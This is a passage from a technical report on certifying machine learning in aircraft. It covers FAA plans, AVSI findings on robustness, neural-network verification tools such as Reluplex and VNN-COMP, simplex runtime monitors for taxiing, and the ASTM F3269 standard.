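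The FAA is at an earlier stage. In July 2024 it released its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which The Air Current described as a 31-page "living document" on how the agency plans to develop assurance methods, with seven guiding principles and an incremental approach. The roadmap is therefore a plan for answering questions like AVSI's. Pham (2024), in *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, traced the roadmap to a 2022 recommendation from the FAA's research advisory committee, even though FAA staff had taken part in AFE 87.

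In the meantime, the FAA has favored discussing individual projects early. Urban Air Mobility News reported that the agency expected to issue a policy statement in late 2024 telling applicants to disclose any use of AI and discuss a path to certification early in development. Such discussions could settle the objectives, data and retraining rules for one product but would not give other manufacturers a general standard. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a research report in the US transportation department's library, still describes uncertainty about how to use these technologies in aircraft and certify them with confidence.

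## What the project said about robustness and runtime monitors

Engineers can limit the behavior of a trained model by analyzing it before flight or monitoring it during flight. Analysis can show how much the model's output changes when its input changes. A monitor can take control away from the model when the aircraft approaches a safety limit. AVSI studied both approaches. Its fourth question was whether a simple monitor with a conventional backup could work for every application, and its findings imply that it could not.

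### Defining robustness

AVSI defined robustness as the tolerance of a system's outputs to variations in its inputs. These might come from an attacker, a noisy camera, a failing sensor or conditions the training data did not cover. AVSI argued that the cause hardly matters, because a system that is too sensitive to its inputs is unsafe.

For a model that outputs a number, AVSI gave this condition:

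|f(x+Δ) − f(x)| ≤ K‖Δ‖

x is the input, Δ is a change to the input, ‖Δ‖ is its size, and K is the most that the output can change per unit of input change. Suppose a network converts an aircraft's heading error into a steering angle, and K is 2. A 0.5-degree error in the heading measurement can then change the steering angle by at most 1 degree.

AVSI considered it relatively easy to make such models robust, because established training techniques can hold K below a chosen value. But a lower K is not always better. At K = 0, the network would give the same steering angle whichever way the aircraft pointed. Meeting the condition also doesn't show that the network's answers are right, since a network that always steers 3 degrees too far left could meet it.

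Classifiers are harder. AVSI's condition for them is that f(x+Δ) = f(x) whenever ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε, which means that no change up to size ε alters the answer for the input x. No useful classifier can meet this condition everywhere, because only a classifier that gives the same answer for every image can. If a photograph of an empty taxiway is blended in tiny steps into one that shows a baggage cart, a useful classifier has to switch from "clear" to "obstacle" at some step, and just before that step a tiny change is enough to alter its answer.

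Engineers can therefore demonstrate robustness only around particular images, and they have to choose ε. AVSI found no useful guidance on that choice in the research it reviewed. Two of the training methods it examined, one by Wong and Kolter and one by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, certify an image when they can prove that no change up to ε alters the network's answer. Both can leave some training images uncertified. AVSI suggested choosing simpler network structures, which are easier to analyze.

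### What Reluplex could prove

A test checks one input at a time, while a mathematical proof can cover every input in a range. AVSI's main example of proof was Reluplex, a program that Katz, Barrett and colleagues described in *Reluplex* (2017). They tried it on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 hidden units and five inputs, which describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to either side.

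The user specifies a range of inputs and an outcome that should never occur. Reluplex then searches for an input in that range that produces the outcome. If it finds one, the user has a counterexample, and if it shows that none exists, the property holds.

The search is difficult because each hidden unit either passes on its sum or outputs zero. With two cases for each of 300 units, there could be 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Once the case for every unit is settled, the problem becomes a set of linear equations and inequalities that the simplex method, a standard algorithm, can solve. This method is unrelated to the simplex architecture for monitors. Reluplex temporarily allows values that don't fit either case, repairs them one unit at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only after repeated repairs fail. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10 percent of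 the units often settled all the others.

They proved that 42 of the networks would never advise "clear of conflict" in specified situations with an intruder directly ahead. For another property, they found an input for which a network's output differed from that of the lookup table it was meant to replace, and they planned to correct this by retraining. Proving one property for 41 networks took about 110 hours in total, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four. The program also used rounded arithmetic, so its proofs were not fully guaranteed.

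The choice of property also matters. In 35 networks, "clear of conflict" could be the worst-scoring option even when the intruder was distant and much slower. This turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice.

AVSI judged that Reluplex could handle only small networks like these. It noted that even a simple network for recognizing handwritten digits might have 630,016 units. Newer programs were much faster, with ReluVal running up to 200 times as fast as Reluplex and Neurify 20 times faster than ReluVal. But AVSI said nobody had yet shown that these techniques could be applied to real systems.

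### Verification tools in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now compare such tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the 2026 results, which show the field's progress since AFE 87.

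| Problem set | What the networks do | Questions | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advise turns to avoid a collision | 186 | 100% |
| Collins Aerospace | Estimate the remaining life of a component | 62 | 100% |
| Aircraft taxiing | Steer along a taxiway | 60 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet | Sort small photographs into 200 classes | 200 | 89% |
| CIFAR-100 | Sort small photographs into 100 classes | 200 | 80% |
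| Certified training | Sort small photographs, after training for robustness | 60 | 63% |

A tool settles a question by proving the property or finding a counterexample. Three tools settled every ACAS Xu question, with a limit of about two minutes per question. Scores for photographs were lower partly because of how the problems were selected. The team behind the winning tool proposed the TinyImageNet and CIFAR-100 sets and left out images that a simpler method could already verify.

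Proofs about image networks are therefore now possible, but they cover less than a certifier would want. The taxiing network has only four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing the surroundings. A built-in image generator turns these into a picture for the controller. A proof covers only the pictures the generator can produce, which may not include everything a real camera could see.

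For ordinary photographs, the property usually checked is that the network's answer stays the same when each pixel value changes slightly. One network in the certified training set classified 84 percent of its test images correctly. The best tool could verify 66 percent as both correct and robust to changes of up to 2 steps on a 255-step brightness scale. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, the figures were 57 and 35 percent. AVSI had described this tradeoff between robustness and the ability to tell classes apart. Even a change of 8 steps is small compared with the effect of a raindrop on the lens, which could hide a baggage cart completely.

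The tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted the results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and found one for the winning tool and 94 for the tool in fourth place. They hope eventually to require tools to supply proofs that others can check. Researchers are still building on the original method. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, presents a verification framework for convolutional networks, a type widely used for images.

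### How a simplex architecture works

Runtime assurance avoids the need to prove everything about a network. Its classic form is the simplex architecture. For example, a network might use a camera to steer an aircraft along the taxiway centerline. The network is the complex function, which nobody can fully verify. A monitor compares the aircraft's position, measured by separate, trusted sensors, with a safe limit. A switch passes the network's commands to the steering until the aircraft reaches the limit, then transfers control to a backup that brings the aircraft to a stop.

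Engineers can develop the monitor, switch and backup under existing standards because they can write complete requirements for them. AVSI said the monitor's assurance level should match how serious a failure of the monitored function would be.

The architecture works only if conventional sensors can measure whether the aircraft is within the safe limit and the monitor detects a problem in time. Suppose the aircraft taxis at 10 meters per second, with its outer wheels 5 meters from the pavement edge when it is on the centerline. If the network steers it 5 degrees off course, it drifts sideways by about 0.9 meters every second. If the backup slows it by 1.5 meters per second every second and doesn't steer, the aircraft drifts another 2.9 meters before it stops. If detection and switching take one second, the limit can be no more than about 1.2 meters from the centerline. If they take three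 seconds, the total drift is 5.5 meters, which is more than the 5 meters available, so no limit would keep the wheels on the pavement.

The monitor and backup also have to be independent of the network. AVSI listed sensors, power, interfaces and computing resources among the things to keep separate. If the monitor relied on the same camera as the network, a dirty lens could corrupt the input to both. The trusted components must control the switch, and they need enough redundancy to cope with failures of their own sensors.

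The backup must be adequate in every situation the designers anticipate. Stopping is usually safe on a taxiway but not in the middle of an active runway, and an airplane in flight cannot stop at all. AVSI called the choice of response the "steering problem" and thought it had received less research because it depends on the application. Several monitors might also react at once. For example, one might command the airplane to stop while another commands it to leave the runway, so engineers have to show that the responses do not conflict.

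These conditions are easiest to meet when the network improves something that a conventional system already does. AVSI mentioned better ride quality and fuel efficiency. If the monitor switches the network off, the aircraft loses the improvement but keeps the basic function.

### When the architecture fails

AVSI expected manufacturers to want machine learning for new functions that conventional technology cannot perform. For these functions, there may be no conventional backup or way to check the network's answer. For example, the manufacturer of the taxiway obstacle detector might not need a network if ordinary sensors could reliably find every person and baggage cart.

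A new function can sometimes be monitored, because checking an answer can be easier than finding it. For example, a network might plan an efficient route through known traffic, and a short program could check that the route stays far enough from every aircraft. But that program needs to know where the traffic is. Monitoring is hardest when the network itself supplies the information the monitor needs.

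As an alternative, AVSI considered monitors that observe a system's internal data and compare them with a reference model, a specification or earlier recordings. A monitor that checks each step before allowing the next can slow the system down, while one that runs in the background takes longer to notice an error. For both kinds, engineers must identify which internal data represent safe behavior. For a neural network, this raises the traceability problem again.

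Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning Components* that monitoring is particularly difficult when the correct answer is unavailable during operation. They use machine learning to produce the monitor. This could help detect declining performance, but a manufacturer would then have to justify trusting a second learned component.

### A classifier that is right 93 percent of the time

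AVSI illustrated the problem with an image classifier whose specification is "correctly classifies images 93% of the time". Developers can test this before flight with labeled images, but a monitor cannot count mistakes in flight because those images have no labels. A single wrong answer also would not violate the specification, which allows an average of seven mistakes per 100 images.

One apparent solution is to run two classifiers and compare their answers. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.0049, or 0.49 percent, of images. Exactly one would be wrong on about 13 percent, and the monitor would detect the disagreement but could not determine which answer was correct. With three classifiers and a vote, at least two would be wrong on about 1.4 percent.

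AVSI saw no clear way to ensure the necessary independence. Two networks trained on similar photographs may well misclassify the same scenes. If half of one classifier's mistakes were on images the other also got wrong, both would be wrong on 3.5 percent of images, about seven times the rate if their errors were independent.

To convert these percentages into a failure rate per flight hour, engineers would also need to know how many images the system processes, how long mistakes persist and how many mistakes in a row create a hazard.

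AVSI suggested monitoring the aircraft's distance from obstacles instead. To measure the distance to other aircraft, a monitor could use ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their own positions. Engineers understand this kind of check well, but it does not verify the classifier, which could mislabel every aircraft without triggering the monitor as long as the distances stayed safe. A monitor using ADS-B would also miss a baggage cart that doesn't broadcast its position, so the safety argument for such an object would have to depend on a backup detector.

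### Current standards and demonstrations

The standards body ASTM International publishes a runtime assurance standard called F3269. The edition in force when AFE 87 reported, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft. The edition now listed as active, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), was still written with unmanned aircraft in mind, but its text says it might also apply to aspects of certifying crewed aircraft. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, discusses the reasoning behind the revision. One of them, the FAA's Mike Vukas, had also worked on AFE 87.

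The 2021 edition of the ASTM standard contains requirements for the monitor, the switch, the backup and an input manager. Its appendices give examples of a machine learning autopilot and of timing requirements. ASTM presents runtime assurance as an alternative to assurance during design, so a manufacturer could use a complex function that lacks the usual DO-178C or DO-254 evidence.

ASTM is also more permissive about updates. AVSI wanted manufacturers to recertify every retrained model, whereas the ASTM standard is meant to let them upgrade the complex function with minimal changes to the original approval. This is reasonable if the monitor and backup protect against every hazard the new version could cause. Like AVSI, ASTM cautions that the architecture may not suit every use.

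Work on the approach continues. A NASA report by Brat and Pai makes separate recommendations for the monitor, the backup and their integration. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) examines the architecture for autonomous systems that use deep learning.

Taxiing has been a common test case for runtime monitors. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) showed a network trained only on afternoon data guiding an aircraft at noon. A monitor slowed or stopped the aircraft when it predicted too large a deviation from the intended path. At NASA's Ames Research Center, He and Schumann combined statistical analysis with runtime monitoring for a camera-based network that keeps an unmanned aircraft on the runway centerline. Both examples support using monitors for steering on the ground, where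 position is measurable and the aircraft can usually stop. They are weaker evidence for functions in flight, where a safe backup is harder to provide.
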